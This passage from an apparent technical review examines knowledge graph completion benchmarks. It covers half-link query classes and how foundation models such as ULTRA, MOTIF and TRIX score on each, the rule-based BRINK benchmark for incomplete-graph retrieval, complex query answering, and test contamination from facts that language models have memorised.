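Popularity ranking can only find an answer that already occurs with the query's relation in the graph. Norway meets this condition in the query about Ben, because the graph lists Ana and Cleo as Norwegian citizens, but Chile does not meet it in the query about Dag. Gregucci, Theeb and colleagues (2026), in *Half a Link can Be Enough to Predict a Whole Link*, combine this distinction with a matching one about the query entity. They split each test triple (h, r, t) into two half-links and look for each in the inference graph.

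- The query half counts as seen if h has the relation r to some entity other than t.
- The answer half counts as seen if some entity other than h has the relation r to t.

These definitions are for the query (h, r, ?). In (?, r, t), the given entity is t and the answer is h, so the two halves swap. The combinations make four classes. The last row of the table covers a hypothetical case in which Ana also acted in Film2 and this is the hidden fact.

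| Query | Answer | Query half | Answer half | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Ben, citizenOf, ?) | Norway | Unseen: Ben has no other citizenship | Seen: Ana and Cleo are citizens of Norway | Answer only |
| (Dag, citizenOf, ?) | Chile | Unseen: Dag has no other citizenship | Unseen: Chile has no other citizens | Neither |
| (?, citizenOf, Norway) | Ben | Seen: Norway has other citizens | Unseen: Ben has no other citizenship | Query only |
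| (Ana, actedIn, ?) | Film2 | Seen: Ana acted in Film1 | Seen: Dag acted in Film2 | Both |

Ben's triple appears twice because its class depends on which end is missing. A benchmark that includes both queries for every triple therefore has equal numbers of answer-only and query-only queries.

A seen half is evidence that an entity can be an answer, though that may not be enough to choose it. It is not leakage, because the test triple is never in the inference graph. If the graph also contained Gus, the Chilean actor in Film2, Dag's query would move from the "neither" class to the "answer only" class, but Norway would still have the higher popularity count. In the "query only" and "neither" classes, the right answer always has a popularity count of zero.

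### The mix in 57 benchmarks

Gregucci and colleagues sorted the test queries of the 57 benchmarks that Galkin and colleagues had assembled to evaluate ULTRA. The table gives the average share of each class, weighting every benchmark equally.

| Benchmarks | Both | Answer only | Query only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transductive (16) | 54.3% | 21.7% | 18.1% | 5.9% |
| New entities (18) | 32.5% | 28.8% | 28.8% | 9.9% |
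| New entities and relations (23) | 38.1% | 28.0% | 28.0% | 5.9% |
| **All 57** | **40.9%** | **26.5%** | **25.5%** | **7.1%** |

Only about one query in fourteen resembles Dag's. The answer-only and query-only shares differ slightly because three transductive benchmarks ask only for tails.

These proportions are a by-product of how designers split the graphs, and they vary widely. In Hetionet, 98% of the queries have both halves seen, while the transductive NELL-995 has no such queries. The proportions also depend on the graph's density. Three of the benchmarks keep 10%, 20% and 50% of FB15k-237's training triples. As the percentage of triples kept increases, the share of queries with both halves seen rises from 29.7% to 41.1% and then 57.6%, and the share with neither half seen falls from 9.2% to 2.8%.

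The first inductive version of NELL-995 is an extreme case. Half of its queries are answer only and the other half are query only. ULTRA's MRR is 1.000 on the answer-only half and 0.513 on the query-only half. This fits the earlier result that popularity ranking put the right answer first for exactly half of this dataset's queries.

### Scores by class

Gregucci and colleagues then compared ULTRA with two later foundation models, MOTIF and TRIX, which were designed to improve its graph of relations. In ULTRA's graph, relations with different meanings can have the same links.

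*How Expressive are Knowledge Graph Foundation Models?* (Huang, Barceló and colleagues, 2025) introduced MOTIF, which also records patterns of three relations. In the toy graph, for example, citizenOf, actedIn and country form a chain from Norway through Ana and Film1. On an artificial task that required larger patterns, ULTRA's accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing, while MOTIF's was 100% if its patterns were large enough. On 51 real graphs the gain was small, with an average zero-shot MRR of 0.378 for MOTIF and 0.374 for ULTRA.

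TRIX records which entities two relations share. In the toy graph, Film1 and Film2 are both tails of actedIn and heads of country. ULTRA represents this as one link, and TRIX as two links labelled with the two films. TRIX also alternates between updating relation vectors and entity vectors, whereas ULTRA finishes the relation vectors before it starts on the entity vectors. In *TRIX*, Zhang, Galkin and colleagues (2025) reported an average zero-shot MRR of 0.390 over 54 graphs, compared with 0.366 for ULTRA.

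The class-by-class comparison covers 51 graphs. It leaves out the three graphs used in pretraining and three others that have no queries in at least one class.

| Class (MRR) | ULTRA | MOTIF | TRIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.547 | 0.529 | 0.561 |
| Both | 0.392 | 0.379 | 0.388 |
| Neither | 0.245 | 0.267 | 0.268 |
| Query only | 0.133 | 0.164 | 0.184 |
| **All queries** | **0.358** | **0.359** | **0.378** |

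All three models do best on answer-only queries and worst on query-only ones, and the classes rank in the same order in each of the three groups of benchmarks. The gap in MRR between the best and worst classes is about 0.4, roughly as large as the models' overall MRRs.

Models with the same average can differ by class. ULTRA and MOTIF are practically tied overall, but MOTIF does better when the answer half is unseen and ULTRA when it is seen. TRIX leads MOTIF by 0.019 overall, but none of that lead comes from the "neither" class.

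The mix of classes can also change a score more than the choice of model does. A model with ULTRA's average score in each class would have an MRR of about 0.39 on a benchmark with Hetionet's mix and 0.32 on one with the mix of the transductive NELL-995. The overall difference between ULTRA and TRIX is 0.02.

Small differences in the "neither" class should be interpreted cautiously, because the average gives every graph the same weight. One Wikidata graph about organisations has only about 15 such queries, while DBpedia100k has about 5,000. MOTIF's lead over ULTRA in this class is small, but it is more convincing because it appears in all three groups of benchmarks.

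### Why known answers get in the way

Models do worse when half of the query has been seen than when neither half has, because a known answer can mislead them. Suppose the graph lists Ana as a Norwegian citizen, and the hidden fact is that she is also a citizen of Chile. The evidence about Ana in the graph points to Norway. Filtered ranking removes Norway from the candidates, but a model that looks for entities similar to the known answer will still rank countries similar to Norway above Chile, so the known answer helps only if the missing one is similar to it.

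Rossi and colleagues had seen the same pattern in embedding models in 2020. Models did better when the training data included many other triples with the same relation and the same answer, such as other people with American nationality. They usually did worse when the query already had many known answers, such as who was born in Chicago. The ranking filtered out the other known answers, so they did not cause the worse results by taking the top places. Both effects were clearest on FB15k and FB15k-237 and much weaker on WN18RR.

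To test for this competition, Gregucci and colleagues took query-only queries from three benchmarks and counted how often ULTRA scored a known answer at least as high as the missing one.

| Benchmark | Known answer scores as high or higher | MRR, all queries | MRR, query only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth inductive WN18RR version | 51.5% | 0.635 | 0.559 |
| DBpedia100k | 66.4% | 0.391 | 0.145 |
| WDsinger | 91.6% | 0.386 | 0.163 |

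The loss is smallest where known answers least often score above the missing one, as the explanation predicts. But these percentages also depend on how many known answers each query has. If a query has k known answers and the missing one is just as plausible as each of them, at least one known answer will score above it k/(k + 1) of the time. That is 50% with one known answer, 67% with two and 92% with eleven. Even the rate on WDsinger could occur without any bias towards known answers. A better test would compare each rate with the one expected from the number of known answers.

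The gap between answer-only and query-only queries might also arise because well-connected entities are easier to predict and more likely to have a seen answer half. Gregucci and colleagues therefore compared answers of similar degree on 17 benchmarks with new entities. For answers with 34 to 55 triples, ULTRA's MRR was 0.511 on answer-only queries and 0.133 on query-only ones. For the best-connected answers, with more than 500 triples, the scores were closer, at 0.859 and 0.721.

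The number of possible answers may also help explain the gap between answer-only and query-only queries. Naming Ben's country, an answer-only query, is easier than picking Ben out of all Norwegians, a query-only one. When Gregucci and colleagues grouped relations by whether they link one or many entities at each end, answer-only queries still scored higher in every group. However, the gap for one-to-one relations was 0.198, less than half the 0.432 for all relations together. The number of possible answers therefore probably explains only part of the gap.

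### A control with frozen weights

A model's advantage on answer-only queries could come from what it learned in pretraining or from the way it passes information through a graph. To separate the two, Gregucci and colleagues gave ULTRA random weights and trained only the final scoring layer, which has 16,641 of the model's 168,705 parameters, on the same three graphs as the original. Bui, Schönlieb and colleagues had already shown in *On the Effectiveness of Random Weights in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) that such networks can perform about as well as fully trained ones on various tasks.

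Gregucci and colleagues highlight the answer-only and query-only results. The other frozen-model figures below are averages of the scores they report for each graph.

| Model (MRR, 51 graphs) | All queries | Both | Answer only | Query only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ULTRA, pretrained | 0.358 | 0.392 | 0.547 | 0.133 | 0.245 |
| ULTRA, frozen random weights | 0.287 | 0.304 | 0.419 | 0.129 | 0.258 |

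The frozen model already scores 0.419 on answer-only queries, so much of the advantage comes from the architecture. For (Ben, citizenOf, ?), the network passes vectors from Ben to Film1, then to Ana and Cleo, and from them along citizenOf to Norway. Because the network marks the query's relation at the start, vectors that arrive along a citizenOf triple differ from those that arrive along other relations, even with random weights, and the scoring layer only has to learn to recognise the difference.

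Pretraining raised ULTRA's score only where the answer half was seen. It made almost no difference where only the query half was seen, and where neither half was seen, the frozen model scored slightly higher. MOTIF and TRIX scored 0.267 and 0.268 on queries with neither half seen, only about 0.01 above it. These results give no sign that pretraining helped with queries like Dag's, though it may still have taught ULTRA something about inference, since gains on a few queries could have been offset by losses on others.

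*Reification as a Transferable Vocabulary* gives evidence that zero-shot performance does not require much training or a special architecture. Its method turns every fact into a node linked to its subject, its object and a node for its relation. Norway is then two steps from citizenOf through any fact that names a Norwegian citizen, so a standard network can easily find answers already seen with the relation. The best of five standard networks, trained for 30 minutes on 4,245 triples, had an average MRR of 0.356 over 40 inductive benchmarks, against 0.373 for ULTRA. Scores for each query class would show whether the standard networks also do well mainly on queries whose answer half is seen.

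### What helps when neither half is seen

A graph of relations can still help with Dag's query. The toy graph links actedIn to citizenOf through Ana, and country to citizenOf through Norway. ULTRA's version already has every link that the hidden triple would create, while TRIX's version would gain links labelled Dag and Chile.

On four benchmarks, Gregucci and colleagues found that among queries with neither half seen, the hidden triple would have added at least one link to ULTRA's graph for 7% to 47% of queries, and to TRIX's for more than 99%. They argue that labels tied to particular entities make TRIX's links less useful for new facts. A simplified TRIX, which processes the relations once and then the entities once, had an MRR of 0.188 in this class, below both ULTRA and the frozen model. The full version, which alternates between updating relations and entities, made up for this weakness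 and reached 0.268, perhaps because alternating gives similar vectors to entities with similar relations.

However, the neither class is not a clean test of inference. It can include WN18RR's reversed *similar to* triples, whose answers can be read off the graph, if the two words have no other *similar to* triples. It can also include queries whose answers cannot be inferred from the graph at all, so building a set of inferable queries requires a separate check.

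### Fine-tuning reorders the models

Low scores on queries with an unseen answer half could mean that the graph lacks the evidence or that the models fail to use it. Gregucci and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning each model separately on the training graph of each benchmark that has new entities and relations. The models then answered queries about the same inference graphs as before, so any gain had to come from using those graphs better. The results below are for 22 benchmarks.

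| Model (MRR) | Both | Answer only | Query only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ULTRA, before | 0.385 | 0.562 | 0.103 | 0.214 |
| ULTRA, after | 0.399 | 0.580 | 0.149 | 0.250 |
| MOTIF, before | 0.372 | 0.545 | 0.142 | 0.229 |
| MOTIF, after | 0.396 | 0.583 | 0.157 | 0.235 |
| TRIX, before | 0.370 | 0.579 | 0.166 | 0.235 |
| TRIX, after | 0.394 | 0.597 | 0.115 | 0.189 |

Before fine-tuning, TRIX performed best on both classes of queries with an unseen answer half. After fine-tuning, it performed worst on both, while ULTRA was best when neither half was seen and MOTIF was best when only the query half was seen. ULTRA's gains show that some of the evidence was already in the graph. Gregucci and colleagues attribute TRIX's decline to its entity-specific links, but TRIX also updates its vectors differently, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

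The change in TRIX is not visible in its overall score. Its MRR, averaged over the 22 graphs, was 0.368 before fine-tuning and 0.366 after, because the gains on seen answers cancelled the losses on unseen ones. Zhang and colleagues' procedure can fall back to the original weights, but Gregucci and colleagues switched this off to measure the effect of fine-tuning alone.

### Other kinds of model

ULTRA, MOTIF and TRIX are all graph neural networks that pass vectors along triples, and the explanation for their scores depends on that design. Gregucci and colleagues made one preliminary check on a different kind of model, FLOCK (Kim, Huang and colleagues, *Flock*, 2025). FLOCK takes random walks through the graph, replaces the names of entities and relations with anonymous labels, and feeds the resulting sequences to another kind of neural network. On the version of FB15k-237 with 10% of the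 training triples, its pattern was almost the same as TRIX's.

| Model (MRR) | All queries | Both | Answer only | Query only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIX | 0.246 | 0.127 | 0.481 | 0.014 | 0.043 |
| FLOCK | 0.246 | 0.127 | 0.476 | 0.018 | 0.055 |

The pattern may therefore come from the queries as well as from graph neural networks, but this result is from a single graph. FLOCK took 147 minutes on it and TRIX took less than one, so a full comparison would be slow.

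Text-based predictors are largely untested on these classes of query. The SEMMA model of Arun and colleagues combines ULTRA's graph of relations with the relations' names, and it is not clear which classes benefit. *RADAR* (2026), which trains a language model to judge whether triples are true, reports separate results for triples with and without entities unseen in training. This is a different division, because Ben and Dag could both be new while the graph still contained other Norwegian citizens and no other Chilean ones.

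An experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows why results for graph models may not carry over to language models. They gave Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 language model, all the triples of a small CoDEx graph and asked it to name the relation between two entities. With real names, it did nearly as well as TRIX. When they replaced the relevant names with placeholders such as "foo" and "bar", its predictions were no longer consistently accurate. When they used numbered labels and shuffled them across three runs, it gave consistent answers to only 38.5% of the queries. The test had only 30 samples and newer models may do better, but this model evidently relied more on the names than on the graph.

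A model that reads text may still have evidence for a query whose half-links are unseen. If Dag's description calls him a Chilean actor, his query is easy even though neither half is in the graph. Sorting queries for such models would therefore require two labels per query, one for its half-links and one for whether the text contains the answer.

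## Building questions whose answers can be inferred

Some held-out facts cannot be inferred from the rest of the graph. Sam Witwer's other ten facts in Wikidata5M-SI don't determine that he was born in Glenview, so a model that names another American town may have reasoned as well as the evidence allows. A test full of such questions has the opposite fault to one with shortcuts, because a model can fail it without reasoning badly. *MissDiag* (2026) similarly argues that when systems answer questions from incomplete graphs, a fall in their scores can reflect the missing evidence, the system's response to it or the evaluation protocol.

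Deleting triples carelessly adds more questions whose answers cannot be inferred. *Evaluating Knowledge Graph Based Retrieval Augmented Generation Methods under Knowledge Incompleteness* (2025) simulated gaps by deleting triples at random or along the path between a question's entity and its answer. In the toy graph, deleting (Dag, citizenOf, Chile) still leaves a path from Dag to Chile through Film2. If (Film2, country, Chile) is also deleted, no path connects them.

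The same group then designed the BRINK benchmark to avoid this (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, *What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?*, EACL 2026). BRINK deletes a fact only if a rule can recover it from facts that stay in the graph.

### Mining the rules

BRINK's designers first run AMIE3, a program that searches a graph for rules. It starts from a conclusion and adds premises one at a time. One rule it could find in the toy graph is the familiar one about actors and film countries. Three numbers describe how good a rule is. ("Head" here means the rule's conclusion, not the head entity of a triple.)

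| Measure | Definition | Toy graph |
|---|---|---|
| Support | Predictions of the rule that are in the graph | 3 (Ana, Ben, Dag) |
| Head coverage | Support divided by all triples with the concluded relation | 3/4 (the rule misses Cleo, who only directed) |
| Confidence | Support divided by all the rule's predictions | 3/3 |

If Ana had also acted in Film2, the rule would predict Chilean citizenship for her as well, and its confidence would drop to 3/4.

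Zhou and colleagues keep rules with a confidence of at least 0.3, a head coverage of at least 0.1 and at most four triples, counting the conclusion. The limit is three triples for the smallest graph. They tried thresholds from 0.1 to 0.6 and found that low ones let in unreliable rules, while high ones favoured certain relations. *Rule2Text* (2025) gives AMIE's default minimum confidence as 0.1, which is lower than BRINK's.

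Confidence treats every unrecorded fact as false. If the toy graph lacked Dag's citizenship, the rule's confidence would be 2/3, although its prediction about Dag would be right. AMIE3 also computes a more lenient version, which counts only predictions about entities with at least one recorded value for the relation. That version excludes Dag and gives 2/2. BRINK requires at least 0.4 on this measure.

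### From a rule to a question

1. For each rule, take up to 30 cases in which the graph contains both the premises and the conclusion.
2. Delete the conclusion and keep the premises. A triple that serves as a premise in another selected case has to stay.
3. Have GPT-4 write a question about each deleted triple, with one of its entities, chosen at random, as the topic and the other as the answer.
4. If too many questions share an answer, keep only a random sample of them.
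5. Look up all the correct answers in the complete graph. The one whose triple is gone is the "hard" answer.

On the toy graph, the rule would delete the citizenships of Ana, Ben and Dag. One question might be "Which country is Dag a citizen of?", and the graph would still contain Dag's film and the film's country.

In a real example from FB15k-237, the question is which currency the budget of *Annie Hall* is in. The graph no longer has that fact, but it records that the film's country is the United States, that the United States contains New York, and that New York's economic output is measured in US dollars. A rule with these three premises gives the answer.

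The dollar is also an easy guess, so step 4 caps the number of questions with the same answer at a fixed share of the total. Zhou and colleagues tried shares from 1% to 20%, which would allow 50 to 1,000 such questions in a set of 5,000. But the cap applies to the whole set, not to each relation, so the dollar could still be the answer to nearly every question about film budgets.

BRINK uses three graphs. Family is a synthetic graph of relatives, and the other two are FB15k-237 and Wikidata5M.

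| | Family | FB15k-237 | Wikidata5M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 145 | 1,066 | 235 |
| Triples before deletion | 17,615 | 204,087 | 20,510,107 |
| Deleted triples | 1,830 | 5,904 | 32,101 |
| Questions | 2,165 | 5,449 | 34,651 |
| Test questions | 198 | 540 | 3,465 |

The Wikidata5M column doesn't fit the stated procedure. With at most 30 cases each, 235 rules could delete no more than 7,050 triples, so the limit must have been higher for that dataset.

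### Recovery without the direct fact

Zhou and colleagues tested six systems that retrieve facts from a graph and pass them to a language model. Three (RoG, GNN-RAG and G-Retriever) trained on BRINK's training questions. The other three (PoG, ToG and StructGPT) used GPT-3.5-turbo without further training. RoG, for example, has a language model propose sequences of relations, finds matching paths in the graph and answers from those paths. ToG lets the model explore the graph step by step. Each system answered the questions twice, once with the complete graph and once with the incomplete one.

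Many questions have several right answers, so the basic score, Hits@Any, counts a question as correct if the system gives at least one of them. A system can earn this without inferring anything. One Family question asks for the brothers of person 139, who has four. Only the triple about brother 205 is a deliberate deletion, so a system may be able to look up one of the others. The Hard Hits Rate corrects for this:

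Hard Hits Rate = share of questions where the system gives the hard answer / Hits@Any.

If a system gets at least one right answer on eight questions out of ten, and the hard answer on two of those eight, its rate is 2/8 = 0.25. A system that could follow the alternative paths should have about the same rate on both graphs. But the rate fell for all six systems on all three graphs, even on Family, where the rules are simple. It fell less for RoG and GNN-RAG than for the untrained systems.

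Exact figures are available for a seventh system, GoG, which was designed for incomplete graphs. The last column multiplies the two before it.

| GoG | Hits@Any | Hard Hits Rate | Questions with the hard answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family, complete | 0.60 | 0.96 | 58% |
| Family, incomplete | 0.58 | 0.28 | 16% |
| FB15k-237, complete | 0.46 | 0.57 | 26% |
| FB15k-237, incomplete | 0.20 | 0.23 | 5% |

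On Family, Hits@Any barely changed, although GoG lost most of the hard answers. On FB15k-237, the Hard Hits Rate understates the loss because its denominator, Hits@Any, also fell. The rate fell by a factor of two and a half, but the share of questions for which the hard answer was found fell by a factor of more than five. The rate is therefore a poor way to compare systems unless Hits@Any is reported with it.

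GoG normally fills gaps by asking its language model for the missing triples. This could not work on BRINK, which replaces entity names with random numbers, so that Barack Obama might become 39.

Averaged over systems and graphs, about 70% of the failures occurred because the system never retrieved a path that supported the answer. In the rest, it retrieved one but still answered wrongly. The language models are now old, but a better one would not help much if the system doesn't retrieve the evidence. *Explore-over-Graph* (2026), which tested a newer system with six language models, also found that retrieval gaps caused most of the remaining errors.

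### Numbers, identifiers and names

Researchers often replace entity names to control for what a language model remembers, and Zhou and colleagues measured the effect of doing so. They ran the systems on FB15k-237 and Wikidata5M, labelling the same entities in turn with random numbers, official identifiers (Obama's in Freebase is /m/02mjmr) and ordinary names. They scored the systems by F1, which combines the share of a system's answers that are right with the share of right answers it finds.

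Random numbers and official identifiers gave nearly the same scores, while names raised them markedly on both the complete and incomplete graphs. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the language models rely heavily on memorised knowledge. The result for identifiers suggests that the models could not use any links they had learned in pretraining between identifiers and entities.

Memory probably explains only part of why names help, however, because they still helped on the complete graph, where the answer could be looked up. A name also indicates what kind of thing an entity is. For example, one BRINK question asks for the source of some mortgage statistics about New York City, and a system answered "Pace University". The name could help a model recognise that a university is an odd answer, but a number gives no such hint.

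### How strongly a rule supports its answer

BRINK guarantees that a rule leads to each hard answer, but the rule may be weak. At the minimum confidence of 0.3, seven of every ten predictions are absent from the graph, and many of those are presumably false. Suppose again that Ana acted in both films. The rule's confidence is 3/4, far above the threshold, so BRINK could delete her Norwegian citizenship and ask about it, even though the remaining facts about her films would support Norway and Chile equally. The question about person 139 has a similar weakness. Its rule infers that 205 is the brother of 139 because 139 is the father of a child whose uncle is 205, but an uncle can also be the mother's brother.

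To check whether their questions were answerable, Zhou and colleagues gave two language models the premises and the rule. GPT-3.5-turbo answered 84% to 88% correctly, depending on the graph, and GPT-4o 90% to 94%. These results are good evidence that the questions are clear and that the models can apply a rule they are given. The check doesn't show whether the premises alone justify the answer, and the six systems were given only the premises.

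Some questions need no inference. One asks for the spouse of the actor Ian Holm. BRINK deleted (Penelope Wilton, spouse, Ian Holm) but kept (Ian Holm, spouse, Penelope Wilton), which answers the question directly. The system that answered "Marriage" to this question had retrieved the right triple. Since the topic is chosen at random, about half of the questions from symmetric relations should be directly answerable in this way. This may help to explain why PoG, which did worse than RoG on most kinds of rule, beat it on symmetric ones. On FB15k-237, 153 of the 1,066 rules have a single premise, like the one-triple rules in the Mannheim baseline. A benchmark meant to test longer inferences would have to exclude these rules or score them separately.

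Mining the rules from the graph that supplies the questions is also circular, because AMIE3 counts the facts that BRINK later deletes as evidence for its rules. In the toy graph, Cleo's is the only citizenship left after deletion. No example of the rule remains, so a system could not learn it. Rules with many more than 30 cases are safer, though several rules may delete facts of the same relation. Using AMIE3 also limits the test, because no question is built from kinds of evidence that AMIE3 cannot express. Zhou and colleagues accept this limit because AMIE3's rules are easy to check, and they suggest adding rules from other programs.

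The trained systems also had an advantage because most test questions rely on rules that produced training questions. BRINK divides its questions at random into training, validation and test sets, and there are about five questions per rule on FB15k-237 and 147 on Wikidata5M. Zhou and colleagues attribute the trained systems' smaller drop to their exposure to incomplete graphs, but practice on the same rules could have the same effect. Testing on rules excluded from training would separate the two explanations.

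Designers can also choose the rules before they build the test. *Revisiting Inferential Benchmarks for Knowledge Graph Completion* (2023) describes 37 benchmarks made this way. Those based on FB15k-237 and WN18RR each test one pattern of inference, such as symmetry, and six others use a set of rules written for a synthetic graph. Such tests show which patterns a model can learn, but not how often those patterns matter in practice.

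BRINK does not hold entities out of training either. Its topic entities keep their other facts in the graph, and a trained system may have seen them in training questions. A designer could adapt the method by mining rules from the training graph only, then keeping a query about a new entity only if the inference graph contains the premises of some rule that gives the answer. In the fully inductive toy test, the seven training triples support the rule about film countries with a confidence of 2/2, and the inference graph contains both premises about Dag, so the query would qualify.

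### Multi-step questions with one missing link

A rule with several premises doesn't always produce a question that needs several steps. *GR-Agent* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which uses the same construction, includes a question asking for the country of Calvados, a French department. Its three-step path runs from Calvados to its capital, Caen, back to Calvados and on to France. The first two steps cancel out, so the single triple (France, contains, Calvados) is enough to answer the question.

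Research on complex queries has the same problem on a much larger scale. These queries combine several links, as in "Which actor performed in a movie filmed in New York City and distributed on Blu-ray?" Models answer them on graphs with some links missing, and the benchmarks assume that longer queries are harder. In *Is Complex Query Answering Really Complex?* (2024, published at ICML 2025), Gregucci, Xiong and colleagues checked how many of the links in these queries were really missing.

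The query "What is the country of a film that Dag acted in?" can be answered with Chile through two links, (Dag, actedIn, Film2) and (Film2, country, Chile). If both are absent from training, a model has to predict both. If only the second is absent, the model can look up the film, and the query becomes ordinary link prediction. Gregucci and colleagues classified each answer by the route with the fewest missing links.

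| Query on FB15k-237 | One missing link | All links missing |
|---|---|---|
| Path of two links | 98.1% | 1.9% |
| Path of three links | 97.2% | 0.1% |
| Three conditions on one answer | 91.6% | 0.2% |

Random splitting makes this almost inevitable. If a share q of the links is missing at random, and a two-link path counts only if at least one of its links is missing, then both are missing with probability

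q² / (1 − (1 − q)²) = q / (2 − q).

The FB15k-237 test set holds about 6.6% of the links. If links were held out independently, about 3.4% of the two-link answers that need at least one missing link would need both. The actual figure is lower, partly because an answer that can be reached by several routes is classified by the easiest one.

The overall scores therefore mostly measure single-link prediction. On three-link paths in FB15k-237, the model QTO had an MRR of 0.156 over all queries, 0.158 on those with one missing link and 0.050 on those with three. Gregucci and colleagues also modified an older model, CQD, to give the highest possible score to any link in the training graph. This small change improved its MRR on 13 of 14 combinations of dataset and query type.

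They also found the opposite fault. Queries that join two conditions with "or" had seemed hard only because of how the benchmarks were built. The benchmarks included answers that met only one condition, with no link in the graph, hidden or visible, for the other. When they dropped these answers, the MRR of one model, GNN-QE, on such queries in FB15k-237 rose from 0.162 to 0.407, close to its 0.428 on single links.

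The new benchmarks balance queries by the number of missing links. For paths of three links, they contain 10,000 query–answer pairs with one missing link, 10,000 with two and 10,000 with three. QTO's MRR on queries with three conditions on one answer fell from 0.546 on the old FB15k-237 benchmark to 0.101 on the new one, and no model was best on most query types. A third benchmark uses dated events from ICEWS18 and hides the later ones. The best MRR on its single-link queries was 0.166, compared with 0.467 for FB15k-237. *CQD-SHAP* (2025) has since adopted two of the new benchmarks.

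Balancing the number of missing links does not ensure that the graph contains evidence for each of them, so part of the fall may come from links that nobody could infer. BRINK ensures that there is a route to the answer, but not that it is the shortest. A designer could combine the two checks by requiring a rule for every missing link, then searching the remaining graph for easier routes and labelling each question by the easiest one found. Simple baselines would still be necessary, because the method in *Counting Still Counts*, which loosens the conditions of a complex query and counts the paths to each candidate, performs about as well as neural models in several cases without any training.

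## Entities a language model has already read about

Sam Witwer is missing from the training graph of Wikidata5M-SI, but he has a Wikipedia article, as does every other entity in the benchmark. Most language models are pretrained on text that includes Wikipedia. If such a model correctly predicts that Witwer was born in Glenview, it may be recalling the fact from his article.

Contamination occurs when a language model's pretraining text contains the test facts. Deleting an entity's triples from the training graph does not prevent it. Contamination is also harder to detect than the leaks in FB15k, which anyone can find by comparing two files, because AI companies rarely publish their pretraining text. A benchmark designer can choose entities newer than the model, change the entities' names, or use a model that never learned facts about particular entities. These methods all reduce what the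 model can recall, but they have different limitations.

### How much of a graph a language model can reproduce

In *Protoknowledge Shapes Behaviour of LLMs in Downstream Tasks*, Ranaldi, Zugarini and colleagues (2025) measured how much of Wikidata and DBpedia language models can reproduce without access to either graph, and called this stored content protoknowledge. In one test, a model had to give the identifier of the missing head or tail of a triple. The triples came from a standard set of questions about the two graphs. The table shows the share of exact answers.

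| Model | DBpedia, tail missing | DBpedia, head missing | Wikidata, tail missing | Wikidata, head missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 58.9% | 39.8% | 28.8% | 17.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 40.6% | 50.0% | 16.8% | 10.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 39.2% | 25.5% | 7.8% | 8.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 10.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

Scores are higher on DBpedia than on Wikidata partly because DBpedia's identifiers contain the entity's name. Wikidata uses codes, such as Q405 for the Moon, so a model may have learned a fact and still not produce the right identifier.

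Another test asked models to match Wikidata numbers with names. GPT-4 got 29 of the 39 most common entities right (74%) and 78 of the next 161 (48%). Only Llama models were tested on 1,000 entities drawn at random, and Llama-3-70B got 24 right. Little-known entities are therefore safer test cases than famous ones. Replacing names with official identifiers is also an unreliable way to hide famous entities, even though these identifiers helped the systems tested on BRINK no more than random numbers did.

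These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones have probably memorised more. AgREE, a web-searching agent that Zhao and colleagues built on the language model DeepSeek-V3, provides one sign of how much a model can answer from memory on a standard benchmark. On the transductive Wikidata5M test, the agent could search Wikipedia and Google, but it answered 4,377 queries without searching. Zhao and colleagues report this as 58.6% of 7,475 queries, but that total cannot be right, because the queries with and without a search add up to at most 5,602. Another of their tables lists 5,133 test queries, which would make the share 85%.

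Not all of these answers came from memory, since the agent also saw a description of the entity and some of its triples. For example, it needed no search to classify the Battle of Baqubah as a battle. The agent was not trained on the graph, but its Hits@1 of 67.2% was higher than the 62.7% of KGT5-context with descriptions, which was trained on it.

### Entities newer than the model

Zhao and colleagues also built a test from entities that should not appear in DeepSeek-V3's training data. They selected 332 Wikidata entities with inception dates between 1 January and 1 May 2025, after the model's training cutoff of July 2024. The entities fall into 20 categories, such as films, music albums and TV shows. The researchers collected all the triples about them and dropped queries with more than ten correct answers, which left 3,664 test triples with 90 relations.

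| Method | Hits@1 | Hits@10 | MRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| KGT5-context with descriptions | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.000 |
| SimKGC | 14.8% | 20.4% | 0.169 |
| ReAct | 30.2% | 30.2% | 0.302 |
| AgREE | 45.2% | 75.5% | 0.553 |

ReAct is an earlier method in which a language model alternates between reasoning and using tools. It ran on DeepSeek-V3, as AgREE did, but could search only Wikipedia, and it gave a single answer, so its Hits@10 equals its Hits@1. AgREE could also search Google and was told to give at least ten answers. Some of AgREE's 15-point lead on Hits@1 may therefore come from the extra search engine rather than better reasoning.

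The two agents' scores mainly measure how well they find and read text. One query was for a cast member of *Us*, a 2025 Thai television series. AgREE's first search returned other Thai series, so it searched again, found a cast list and copied the names, including the right one. This is information extraction, as it is when a description contains the answer. Unless the tester blocks it, a web search can also return the entity's own Wikidata page. To test inference about new entities, a designer would have to turn off search and supply a fixed set of context facts.

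A model may be able to guess some facts about a new entity without a search. AgREE skipped the search for 455 of the 3,664 queries (12.4%). For one entity in the benchmark, a hotel called Hampton by Hilton Potsdam Babelsberg, two of the facts to predict are that it is in Germany and that Hilton Worldwide owns it. The benchmark also includes Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a model trained before that release could still know that Anthropic makes the Claude models. The date filter rules out memorised facts about the entity itself, but a model can still use what it knows about the entity's neighbours and any clues in the name.

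An inception date records when something began, but people often write about things before they begin. One of the benchmark's entities is *Moonlight Mystique*, a Chinese drama with an inception date of 7 January 2025. Wikidata numbers its entries roughly in order of creation, and the number for this series is about 5.6 million lower than the one for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out seven weeks later. The entry was therefore probably created months before the series was released. A stricter filter would use the date of the first mention anywhere on the web, which is much harder to establish.

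This control also stops working over time, because entities from early 2025 are not new to models trained since then. A designer therefore has to rebuild the test for each generation of models. Zhao and colleagues planned to release code that does this for any period.

### A score of exactly zero

The 0.0% for KGT5-context is hard to reconcile with an earlier result on Wikidata5M-SI, where the same kind of model, given descriptions but no context facts, had an MRR of 0.417. Zhao and colleagues attribute the 0.0% to the entities' absence from the training data, but the test entities in Wikidata5M-SI are also absent from the training graph. Pretraining can't explain the difference either, because KGT5 models aren't pretrained.

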